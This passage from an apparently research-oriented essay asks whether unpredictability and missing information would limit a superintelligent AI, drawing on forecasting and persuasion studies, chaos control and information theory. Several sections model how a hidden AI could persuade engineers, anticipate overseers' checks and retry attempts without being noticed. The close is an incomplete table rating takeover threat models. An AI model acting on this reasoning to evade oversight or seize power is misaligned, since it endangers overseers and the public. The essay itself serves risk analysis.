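| Electrons | Fast, rough method | Slower, more accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
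| 1,000 | 16 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Even a refined version of the slower method gets the band gap of diamond wrong by 8 percent. A perfect calculation would still not be enough to predict all the properties of a real piece of silicon, because they depend on impurities that someone has to measure.

Better approximations may exist, and a superintelligence would be well placed to find them. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft trained a neural network called Skala on very accurate calculations for small molecules. It could predict the energy needed to pull such molecules apart about as accurately as chemists usually require, using little more computation than a fast method. The training needed no new laboratory data because the examples were calculated from known physics. titotal replies that there must be some limit to the accuracy possible in a given time and that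 nobody knows where it lies, which is a good reason to doubt confident claims in either direction.

Rough simulations are still useful for deciding what to test. If a quick calculation correctly rules out 90 percent of a thousand candidate materials, a laboratory has to make only the remaining hundred.

### Amodei's limiting factors and his critics

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* lists five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world (such as how fast cells grow), the need for data, the inherent complexity of some systems (including chaotic ones), the constraints people impose through laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Amodei expects intelligence to eventually find ways around all of these except the laws of physics.

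Even when studies exist, they may not provide enough data to settle a question. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* gives the example of a genetic variant that seemed to predict how well patients respond to metformin, a diabetes drug. A 2011 study found the link in two groups of patients and suggested a plausible mechanism. A year later, a study of people at risk of diabetes found no link, but a later analysis that pooled five groups found it again. Small differences in how researchers designed the studies led to opposite conclusions.

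Despite these limits, Amodei predicts that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, about a tenfold speed-up. He argues that a small number of discoveries, such as CRISPR and new kinds of microscope, drive much of the progress, and that scientists could have made many of them years earlier. According to the waiting-time formula, faster thinking alone could produce a tenfold speed-up only if unavoidable waiting made up no more than a tenth of the time. If waiting makes up near 60 percent, most of the gain has to come from choosing better projects, running more of them at once and shortening the experiments.

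Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that an AI could get very far working only inside a data centre. He argues that systems become good at what they can practise, and that for most tasks the necessary data do not exist in any form. There are plenty of books about negotiation, but few complete records of negotiations. Being able to learn from fewer examples would not help where there are none. An AI that made up its own exercises might get better at the exercises but not at the task, because it would have nothing real to check them against. Reed compares this to his own elaborate plans for a twelve-hour board game, which tend to fail within minutes of the start.

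Reed's argument is strongest for tasks that depend on what other people want, since people may not reveal their preferences until they act. It also applies only to an AI that is cut off from the world. Reed accepts that superintelligence is possible and expects it to develop through use across the economy. An AI connected to a laboratory can use experimental results to correct its errors every day.

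Other critics think Amodei is too cautious. They point out that nobody knows what a far better mind could discover from today's data, and that human brains of similar size already differ greatly in scientific ability. Some add that the known laws of physics fit on a postcard, so in principle experiments in biology mainly save computation. But predicting anything from those laws also requires knowing the starting conditions. Someone who knew all of physics but had never seen a dog could not work out that dogs exist, let alone how a dog's liver would process a new drug. The more careful critics accept this and claim only that a superintelligence would need far fewer experiments than people do. CRISPR's history partly supports that claim, although it doesn't show how many fewer.

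### Running experiments in parallel

A superintelligence could also get more data by running more experiments. In 2025 researchers at MIT reported that an AI-guided robotic laboratory had explored more than 900 chemical recipes for a fuel-cell catalyst and run 3,500 tests in three months, or almost 40 a day. Biologists can already alter thousands of genes in a single dish by changing a different gene in each cell and reading the results afterwards.

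AI can also take over much of the work between experiments. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes plans for agents to handle the analysis and coordination that slow laboratories down. Some obstacles agents face today are easy to remove. In a test described in Anthropic's *Agents in biology*, even the strongest models fetched genetic sequences from a public database unreliably until researchers gave them a purpose-built retrieval tool, which raised accuracy to almost 100 percent.

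Parallel work helps less when each experiment depends on the last. Suppose a project needs ten rounds of one month each, and each round has 20 possible results, each calling for a different next step. To finish in a month, a laboratory would have to prepare for every possible sequence of results, about ten trillion in all. A good reasoner could predict the likely results and prepare only for those. But it would lose time whenever it was wrong, and it would learn the least from the rounds it could predict with confidence.

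Neither planning nor robots can shorten some of the waiting. It might take decades to learn whether a drug slows ageing in people, however many volunteers take it. The usual way round this is to measure something that changes sooner, such as a chemical in the blood. This worked well for HIV, where the amount of virus in the blood after a few months was a good guide to how patients would fare.

In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed two drugs, encainide and flecainide, to people with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. These patients were more likely to die, and the drugs made their heartbeats more regular, so it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives. When researchers ran a large randomised trial, 56 of the 730 patients on the drugs died, compared with 22 of the 725 on a placebo. A more intelligent doctor might have been more suspicious of the theory, but only the trial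 showed that the drugs were killing people.

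## Predicting and persuading people

Many catastrophic scenarios depend on people as well as on biology and physics. An AI that needs a laboratory to make something dangerous has to get someone there to accept the order, and an AI that is hiding a plan has to guess what its overseers will check. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, describes an extreme story in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in a later conversation. That change starts a chain of events that ends with nanofactories able to kill everyone. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because chaos would make some link unpredictable. But AI Impacts adds that few people's worries about AI rest on a story like this.

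More plausible scenarios require an AI to predict what a particular person will do, forecast public events such as elections and wars, or change people's opinions. These are separate skills. A shop can increase its sales without knowing which customers will buy, and a doctor who correctly predicts that a patient will keep smoking may be unable to get the patient to quit.

### Thirteen thousand facts about each family

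In 2020 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and many colleagues published the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest in predicting how individual lives turn out. The contest used a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000, most of them to unmarried parents. Contestants received almost 13,000 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected by the time the children were nine. They also received six outcomes at age 15 for half the families and had to predict the same outcomes for the other half. The outcomes were the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family was evicted or short of essentials, and whether the parent looking after the child lost a job or took part in job training.

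The organisers scored each of the 160 teams with

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model ÷ squared error of guessing the average).

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best models scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only 11 percent. If guessing the average missed a child's GPA by 0.70 points, the best model would miss it by about 0.63. A simple model with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the best models.

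To find out why, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and published their explanation in 2024. Part of the error came from information missing from the data, either because the surveys didn't cover it or because it concerned events after the last survey. For example, a survey at age nine can't record that a neighbour starts helping the child with homework at 12. No method that uses the same data can remove this error. The rest arose because a few thousand families are too few to show how 13,000 variables combine. A superintelligence could reduce that part by using knowledge about families from other sources, but the contest scores don't show how large each part was.

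Richer records can help predict some outcomes. In 2023 Germans Savcisens and colleagues described life2vec, a model trained on Danish government records of the jobs, incomes and health of about six million people. They tested it on people aged 35 to 65, about half of whom had died within four years, and it classified about 78 percent of them correctly. Deaths are much rarer in the general population at that age. Suppose that 20 people in a thousand will die, and that the model correctly classifies 78 percent of those who will die and 78 percent of those who won't. It would flag about 16 of the 20, but also about 216 of the others, so only 7 percent of the people it flagged would die. Those predictions could be useful to an insurer, which needs only averages, but not to someone whose plan depended on one person's death.

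Both tests involved predicting years ahead from fairly coarse records. An AI that could read someone's messages would have much better data for predicting what they will do tomorrow, but it would still miss the events that change their life three years later.

### Forecasting against professionals

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

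Since 2024 the forecasting website Metaculus has held tournaments in which AI programs, or bots, and professional forecasters answer the same questions about future events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. No model can have seen the answers in training, because they don't exist yet. The ten professionals have three days for each question and can read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots have an hour and a half and can't see what the professionals think. Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions, and compares them with the combined forecasts of the professionals:

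score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for it).

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published the latest figures on 1 December.

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
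| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero would be a tie. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means about a quarter of one percent less, a difference that could easily be luck. When Metaculus ranked every forecaster individually, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

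A second comparison gives a similar result. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people who mostly worked alone, although teams forecast better. The institute acknowledges that its human baseline is old and planned a new round for autumn 2026. Neither objection applies to the Metaculus tournaments, where the professionals confer and answer the same questions in the same season as the bots.

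Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the AI models may just be copying the market price. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that no forecaster on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten the market price after correcting for the number of forecasters tested (527). Perhaps the price already reflects nearly all the available information, or perhaps neither people nor current models are good enough to improve on it.

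The tie at Metaculus is also ambiguous, because humans and machines would get similar scores either if both had reached the limit of what anyone can predict or if the machines were passing human level and would go on to do much better. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten accepts that some barrier exists but says it is unclear whether it lies near today's best forecasts or far beyond them. People could have asked the same question about weather forecasts in 1990, which have improved a great deal since.

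One reason to expect further progress is that forecasting bots can read so much. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he explains that he has changed his mind. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose program read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travels. He says a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Human forecasters went without this information only because they lacked the time to look for it.

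Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has narrowly held so far. AI has caught up with trained humans but hasn't clearly overtaken them. The bots closed a 20-point gap in little more than a year, and their progress is unlikely to stop exactly at the human level.

Steering events also requires conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic win in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. An AI choosing between plans would need such forecasts about its own actions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional questions, such as whether the Democrats will win, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. They are hard to test because only one of the alternatives ever happens, as with the patient who either takes the drug or doesn't. An AI could learn from many past cases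 of a common action, such as cutting a price, but there may be none for an unprecedented one.

### Out-arguing the champions

There is more evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

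The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics they expected to argue best, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion on the 100-point scale, compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
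| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After eight hours of practice with it, the debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. Forcing the AI to write messages of human length at human speed eliminated its lead. Normally it replied in under a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims in a conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Groups of persuaders that made more claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

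In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

Most of the AI's effect on opinions wore off, shrinking from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months after the conversations. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision about donating. A single conversation may be enough to get someone to act soon afterward, but a superintelligence whose plan needs lasting support would have to keep persuading people.

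Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about persuading people to act against their own interests, so these experiments do not strictly refute them. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and a donation cost participants at most £1. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, draws a related distinction between persuasion, which offers people reasons they can examine, and manipulation, which deceives them.

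There is also some evidence about deception. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which language models discussed conspiracy theories with almost 4,000 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, although a later correction reversed the increase. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a covert experiment by researchers in Zurich on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI accounts invented identities, including a trauma counsellor, and ranked above about 98 percent of real users at changing people's views. However, visitors to that forum are unusually willing to listen.

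### Getting people to listen

Most people do not volunteer for a long argument with a chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion during ordinary use. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of these then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted support for the policy by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

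Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone into an open debate. Their result might also reflect how rarely people discuss economic policy when they ask a chatbot for recipes or help with a spreadsheet. A chatbot that kept raising the subject would have more opportunities to persuade its users, but they would be more likely to notice.

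Campaigns ran into the same difficulty in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that when one campaign had chatbots text voters, only 1.7 percent replied. At that rate, texting a million voters would bring 17,000 replies. Even if the chatbot shifted those who replied by 21 points, as in the open conversations, only about 3,600 people would change sides, or 0.36 percent of those contacted. That could decide only a very close race. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising, yet Democrats did about four points better than the polls suggested in key races. This is weaker evidence, because many other things affect an election.

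For these reasons, Linch puts current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and a typical professional at influencing people, which includes building relationships and holding attention as well as winning arguments. A superintelligence might be much better at getting people to listen, for example by becoming an adviser they consult every day, but the experiments so far don't test that.

### Chaos in the brain

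Heninger's more fundamental reason to doubt that a superintelligence could control people is that neurons can behave chaotically, both individually and in small networks. Small uncertainties about their state typically grow severalfold within seconds. AI Impacts, which published his investigation of chaos, infers that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physics allows would stop matching the original after about a second.

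This would rule out one powerful way of manipulating someone, in which an AI simulates the person, tries thousands of opening lines on the simulation, and uses whichever worked best. If the simulation soon stops behaving like the person, the AI has to rely on general knowledge of how people tend to react, just as weather forecasters fall back on long-run averages. Heninger and Johnson conclude that it would be harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over anyone. AI Impacts thinks the limit on persuasion may be fairly low, and suggests checking this against the most effective brainwashing humans have achieved, though it had not done so.

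The premise is uncertain for the brain as a whole. Electrical recordings from the scalp are unpredictable, but researchers can seldom tell whether the cause is chaos or noise. AI Impacts also concedes that much behaviour is obviously predictable. For example, almost any adult asked to add two and three will answer five, whatever their individual neurons are doing.

A simulation can be useful without being exact. Suppose an AI runs a simulated conversation a hundred times with each of two opening lines, varying the starting conditions slightly. If one line succeeds 60 times and the other 40, the AI should use the first, even though it can't tell how the real conversation will go. Meteorologists use sets of forecasts in the same way. The method fails if the simulated frequencies differ from the real ones, as they might if the brain is one of the chaotic systems whose statistics change over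 time.

### Influence without exact prediction

Any chaos in human brains was also present in the participants in the persuasion experiments. Nobody could have predicted which of them would change their minds, yet the AI beat the human persuaders on all ten policies. Its advantage seems to have come from supplying more arguments, which doesn't require a detailed model of each listener. In an experiment by Argyle and colleagues (2025), tailoring a political message to its recipient worked little better than sending everyone the same message.

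In a large group, the number of people who respond a certain way can be predictable even when no individual's response is. Suppose a fraudulent email deceives one recipient in a thousand, and each person responds independently. A sender who emails a million people can expect, with 95% probability, between about 940 and 1,060 victims without knowing who they will be.

Conversation also reduces the need for prediction, because each reply shows the persuader how the person reacted to the last argument. If an appeal to cost fails, the persuader can try fairness next. It is less clear how much this helps in practice. Argyle and colleagues found that letting people discuss the issue with an AI was also little more persuasive than a generic message. The AI that beat the debaters lost its lead when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did, even though it could still respond to everything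 people told it.

Averages are less useful to an AI that needs one particular person, such as the only engineer who can approve a change. An AI with a 10 percent chance of persuading that engineer will probably fail. If any one of 50 engineers would do, and their answers are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is over 99 percent. But the AI would usually have to approach several engineers before one agreed, and any who refused might report it. If one in five of those who refuse reports the AI, its chance of finding a willing engineer before anyone reports it is about 36 percent.

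## How an agent can succeed without the missing information

The main reply to the argument that missing information would hold a superintelligence back is that achieving a goal often takes much less knowledge than predicting how it will be achieved. For example, an AI that can't predict which of 50 engineers will agree to a request can still expect at least one of them to agree.

### How experts play pinball

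Expert pinball players can score without predicting how the ball will bounce among the table's round disks. As Heninger described, they catch the ball on a flipper, one of the small bats at the bottom of the table, and shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. The ball spends little time among the disks, so the chaos there hardly matters. Yet after calculating that nobody can predict more than about 12 bounces, Heninger inferred that a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently.

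Players give the same advice. The UK champion Craig Pullen says in *how to play pinball ball control* that a trapped ball is the ideal situation. Pinball Mastery's *20 tiny tips* explains that a shot from rest is repeatable, whereas a moving ball arrives with a different speed and spin each time. The *Player Guide* from PAPA, a players' association, recommends trying various shots on an unfamiliar machine to find out what they do.

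Readers on the forum LessWrong objected that a limit on predicting a pinball's bounces sets no clear limit on the score. AI Impacts accepts that an AI could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic areas. Some readers added that anyone who badly needed a high score could open the machine or drag the ball with a magnet.

The LessWrong post *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that if plans need predictions and chaos makes the world unpredictable, then humans should not be able to achieve much either. To avoid this conclusion, a sceptic would have to show that humans have already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, and that nobody could find a way around the chaos that remains. According to the post, there is no good reason to assume this. That is a fair point about the burden of proof, but it doesn't support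 the post's stronger claim that chaos would not stop a superintelligence from taking over, because nobody knows how many useful patterns remain, and there may be few.

### Steering by correction

Feedback control means repeatedly measuring the result and correcting it, instead of predicting everything in advance. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast or advance notice of when someone will open a window. It needs only a thermometer and a heater strong enough to replace the heat that escapes.

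Suppose a pinball player could nudge the ball after every bounce, using a camera that locates it to within 0.01 millimetres. If each bounce multiplied errors by five, the ball would soon go off course without nudges. But if the player nudged it after each bounce, the error would grow to only 0.05 millimetres before being measured and corrected, however many times the ball bounced.

Steering still requires information, but the player can gather it over time. To predict where the ball will be after 100 bounces, the player would have to measure its starting position with about 10^70 times the precision wanted in the prediction, which takes 232 extra bits. Steering the ball through 100 bounces takes at least as many bits in total, but the camera can collect them at 2.3 bits per bounce. Engineers have proved a general version of this result. As *Control Capacity* (2017) explains, the link between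 sensor and controller must carry information at least as fast as the system creates uncertainty.

Speed can also make up for weak nudges and poor predictions. If the player corrected the ball only after every third bounce, the error would grow to more than a millimetre each time, and each nudge would have to be 25 times as large.

Fusion engineers depend on fast correction. In a tokamak, magnets hold a ring of hot plasma in place. *Praxist* (2026) describes a simulation of a device like Britain's MAST-U, in which uncontrolled plasma runs away vertically at rates that match experiments on the real machine. A controller modelled on the one in MAST-U has a separate feedback loop just to hold the plasma's vertical position. Because it corrects that position so frequently, the controller does not have to predict where the plasma would go if left alone.

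The same reasoning applies to forecasts. A ship's captain who needs two days to sail out of a storm's path can manage with a reliable five-day forecast, even if the voyage takes a month. *Prediction* (Millner and Heyen, 2021) models someone who keeps adapting to a changing world and faces higher costs for sudden changes than for gradual ones. In this model, short-range forecasts can be much more valuable than long-range ones, even when adjustments are expensive and the distant future is very uncertain. The exception is a decision that nobody can revise, such as a plan that consists of a single irreversible act. The American Economic Association's summary of the work gives the example of farmers, who have one chance to choose the right crop.

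### Controlling chaos with small nudges

Around 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann said of the future: "All stable processes, we shall predict. All unstable processes, we shall control." The physicist Freeman Dyson later called this a mistake, because a small push to a chaotic system seemed only to replace one chaotic motion with another. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 2000) describes Dyson's view as the accepted wisdom until 1990.

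That year, *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed how to do what von Neumann had imagined. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many regular cycles, any of which it could repeat forever if nothing disturbed it. The cycles are unstable, like a ball balanced on a saddle, so the system never stays on one for long, but it eventually comes close to every one of them. The controller first watches the system to find a useful cycle and learn how the system moves nearby. It then waits until the system comes close to that cycle and makes a small adjustment at each step to keep it there. The controller does not need to know the system's equations in advance.

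A simple model of an insect population shows how small the adjustments can be. Write x for this year's population in millions. Next year's is

next x = r · x · (1 − x),

where r is the growth rate. With r = 3.8 the population changes chaotically from year to year, but in theory it could stay at exactly 736,842. Suppose it happens to reach 740,000, about 3,000 too many. Left alone, it would be almost 6,000 too low the next year and more than 10,000 too high the year after. If a keeper provides slightly more food, so that r rises to 3.83 for one year, the population falls to within about 100 of the target. The next correction can then be far smaller.

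Limiting the keeper to smaller nudges means a longer wait before the method can work. If the keeper could change r by only 0.1 percent, the method would work only once the population came within about 400 of the target by itself. In the example that Ott and colleagues tested, halving the largest permitted nudge more than doubles the average wait. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) found a way to shorten the wait by using the system's sensitivity to steer it quickly towards the target.

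Researchers have used the method to stabilise real systems, and *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) lists a vibrating magnetic ribbon, an electronic circuit, a laser, a loop of heated fluid and a chemical reaction. These are all small systems that researchers can watch closely. Dubé and Després warn that noise can knock a system off its cycle and that the system's properties may drift, so the controller has to keep relearning them. They report that early excitement about using the method to control the brain gave way to "a healthy skepticism".

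Controlling the weather is still mostly an idea. *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method* (2024) used small, local and occasional nudges to prevent extremes in a simple model of the atmosphere, but the nudges had to be larger when the controller estimated the current state from fewer simulations. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) reports similar success in another simple model, which leaves out the physics of real methods such as cloud seeding. Japan has a research programme that aims to reduce heavy rain by 2050, according to *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026). AI Impacts points out that one well-chosen small disturbance would not be enough, because anyone controlling the weather would have to adjust their inputs every day as new uncertainty built up.

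People are harder to steer than plasma because they use feedback too. If an outsider nudges a company towards a bad decision, its managers may see the results and change course, so a nudge that would work on a passive system may achieve nothing.

### How much a controller needs to know

The physicists Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on what feedback can achieve. They measure a system's disorder by its entropy, the average number of bits that someone would need to specify its exact state. Their bound is

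reduction in disorder with feedback ≤ best reduction without measuring + information gathered.

Suppose a lamp in a locked room is equally likely to be on or off, so the uncertainty about its state is one bit, and a button outside toggles it. Pressing the button blindly leaves the odds unchanged. Someone who can see light under the door gains one bit and can make sure the lamp ends up off. A light sensor that is right 90 percent of the time provides only 0.53 bits, and even a superintelligence relying on it would leave the lamp on at least one time in ten.

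If the button always turned the lamp off, nobody would need to check whether the lamp was on before pressing it. This kind of control is the part of the bound that needs no measurement, and engineers use it often. An overflow pipe, for example, stops a tank from filling past a certain level without a gauge. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, two rods joined end to end, whose swinging can be chaotic. A motor can force it to stand upright by vibrating it rapidly, without responding to its position.

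Without such a device, an agent that can't predict a system needs sensors to control it. Touchette and Lloyd apply their bound to the method of Ott and colleagues and show that a controller that can't measure the system's state only disturbs it further. *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) extends the bound to repeated measurements and finds that only new information counts toward it, so a second sensor that always agrees with the first adds nothing. Feedback also can't correct a hidden state that never affects any sensor.

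### When to measure first

Getting more information usually takes time, effort or money, so an agent has to decide whether it is worth getting. Suppose a farmer can drill for water. A successful well brings a profit of $100,000, a dry hole loses $60,000, and a survey that shows whether there is water costs $10,000. The table gives the farmer's average profit after subtracting the cost of any survey.

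| | 40% chance of water | 95% chance of water |
|---|---|---|
| Drill at once | $4,000 | $92,000 |
| Do a perfect survey first | $30,000 | $85,000 |
| Do a survey that is right 90% of the time | $22,400 | $82,000 |

When the chance of water is 40 percent, the farmer should do the survey first, because it will usually prevent an expensive mistake. A perfect survey would raise the average profit from $4,000 to $40,000 before subtracting its cost, so the farmer could pay up to $36,000 for it. When the chance is 95 percent, the farmer should drill without a survey.

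The less reliable survey is worth nothing in the second case, because even after a bad result the chance of water would be 68 percent and drilling would still be the better choice. Information has value only if it could change what the agent does, so an agent can ignore most of what it doesn't know and focus on the few facts that its decision depends on.

The calculation can also account for secrecy and haste. If the survey gave a rival time to buy the land, or warned a neighbour who would object, the farmer would have to subtract the resulting loss from the survey's value.

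### Plans that need less information

An agent can also choose a plan that works in every plausible case. Suppose a driver has to reach a town within four hours. The direct route takes two hours if a bridge is open, but six if the driver finds it closed and has to turn back. A longer road always takes three. If the bridge is closed one day in ten, the direct route takes 2.4 hours on average, about half an hour less than the longer road. But a driver who takes the longer road always arrives on time, without needing to know whether the bridge is open.

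Such plans protect only against the possibilities the planner has thought of. A landslide could block the longer road as well. A better reasoner would probably think of more possibilities but could still miss some, especially when planning something nobody has tried before.

An agent can also make its surroundings more regular. A gardener who can't predict frost can grow tomatoes in a heated greenhouse. Factories and railways likewise depend less on forecasting because their builders removed much of the variation in advance.

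Regular surroundings also make learning by experiment easier. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that works the joystick of an old video game while a camera films the screen, controlled by a program that improves by trial and error. The system costs less than $1,000 and ran for weeks without a mechanical failure. But small differences between the conditions in which the program learned and those in which it later played could make it play much worse. An agent that practises in one place and acts in another may have the same problem.

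Experiments and new sensors can supply facts that every plan needs, but each laboratory result may take months. Both also require things an AI might not have, such as money, equipment and people willing to help.

### Trying again and again

An agent that can't tell which attempt will work can make many. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

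1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent that makes twenty independent attempts, each with a 10 percent chance of success, has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^20). But if each attempt also has an independent 10 percent chance of being noticed, the chance that all twenty go unnoticed is 12 percent.

An agent that can stop after its first success does better than this. If people are equally likely to notice an attempt whether or not it works, and the agent must give up once someone notices, its chance of succeeding unseen is about 47 percent. That is still much lower than 88 percent, and it would be lower again if early failures made people more watchful, even without being noticed.

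These figures also assume that the attempts fail for unrelated reasons. A thief who tries twenty copies of the same key is no more likely to open a lock than one who tries a single copy. In each column of the next table, a single attempt succeeds 10 percent of the time on average, but the columns differ in how that chance varies across the situations an agent might face.

| Attempts | Always 10% | Anywhere from 0 to 20%, equally likely | 20% in half of situations, zero in the rest | Certain in a tenth of situations, zero in the rest |
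|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 76% | 49% | 10% |
| 80 | 99.98% | 94% | 50% | 10% |

About seven more attempts halve the chance of total failure in the first column, but in the second, each halving requires roughly doubling the number of attempts. Researchers see this slowdown when AI models repeatedly attempt sets of problems that vary in difficulty. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) adds that a model cannot solve some problems however many attempts it makes.

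AI systems tend to make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The models were not the latest, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. A thousand copies of one AI might therefore provide far fewer than a thousand independent attempts, unless they deliberately tried different approaches.

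Repeated attempts also help only if the agent can recognise success, as a thief trying keys can when one turns. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models, and at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of them. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, fewer than the best single model, because the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. Someone comparing the 15 answers may not know which to believe.

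If the agent can also recognise partial success, it needs far fewer attempts. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 attempts, because they can solve one dial at a time. Defenders can remove this advantage by ensuring that a failed attempt reveals only that it failed.

### Where the barrier remains

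These methods can let an agent succeed despite missing information, but it has to spend time on experiments, find equipment for measuring and correcting, and risk being seen while it does so. Greater intelligence can reduce the time, equipment and risk involved, for example by picking the one measurement that matters, but it seldom eliminates them.

Missing information is an absolute barrier only when an agent can neither measure what it needs to know nor change the situation so that the information no longer matters. Someone who has to call a single fair coin toss without touching or watching the coin faces this barrier. Nobody can recover a past event that left no trace. A message encoded with a one-time pad is safe only while the eavesdropper has nothing but the coded text, since a camera behind the recipient's chair could read the message after it is decoded.

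## Which catastrophic scenarios the limits weaken

Some accounts of an AI catastrophe rely more than others on the AI correctly guessing an unpredictable event, though no serious account depends on a single such guess. Four questions help to distinguish them: what the AI must know for the plan to work, whether it can learn this in advance, whether anyone would notice it learning, and whether it can try again if an attempt fails.

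Thieves planning to rob a museum, for instance, need to know when the guards change shifts. They can find out by watching the building for a week, although a guard might notice them. If they run into a lock they didn't expect, they can come back another night with better tools. But if the painting they want is on show for only one evening, the same lock ruins the plan.

The table puts these questions to six threat models. The last column is a rough judgement, since nobody has measured any of this.

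| Threat model | What must the AI know? | Can it learn this in advance? | Would anyone notice? | Can it try again? | How much the limits weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden strike with untested technology | whether the technology works in the real world | mostly by testing it | probably, if the tests are large | rarely | a lot |
| Disarming nuclear strike | where nearly all missile submarines are at one moment | no, because they move | probably | no | a lot |
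| Engineered pandemic | how a pathogen behaves in people | partly | possibly | not without warning people | a lot for a new pathogen, less for a known one |
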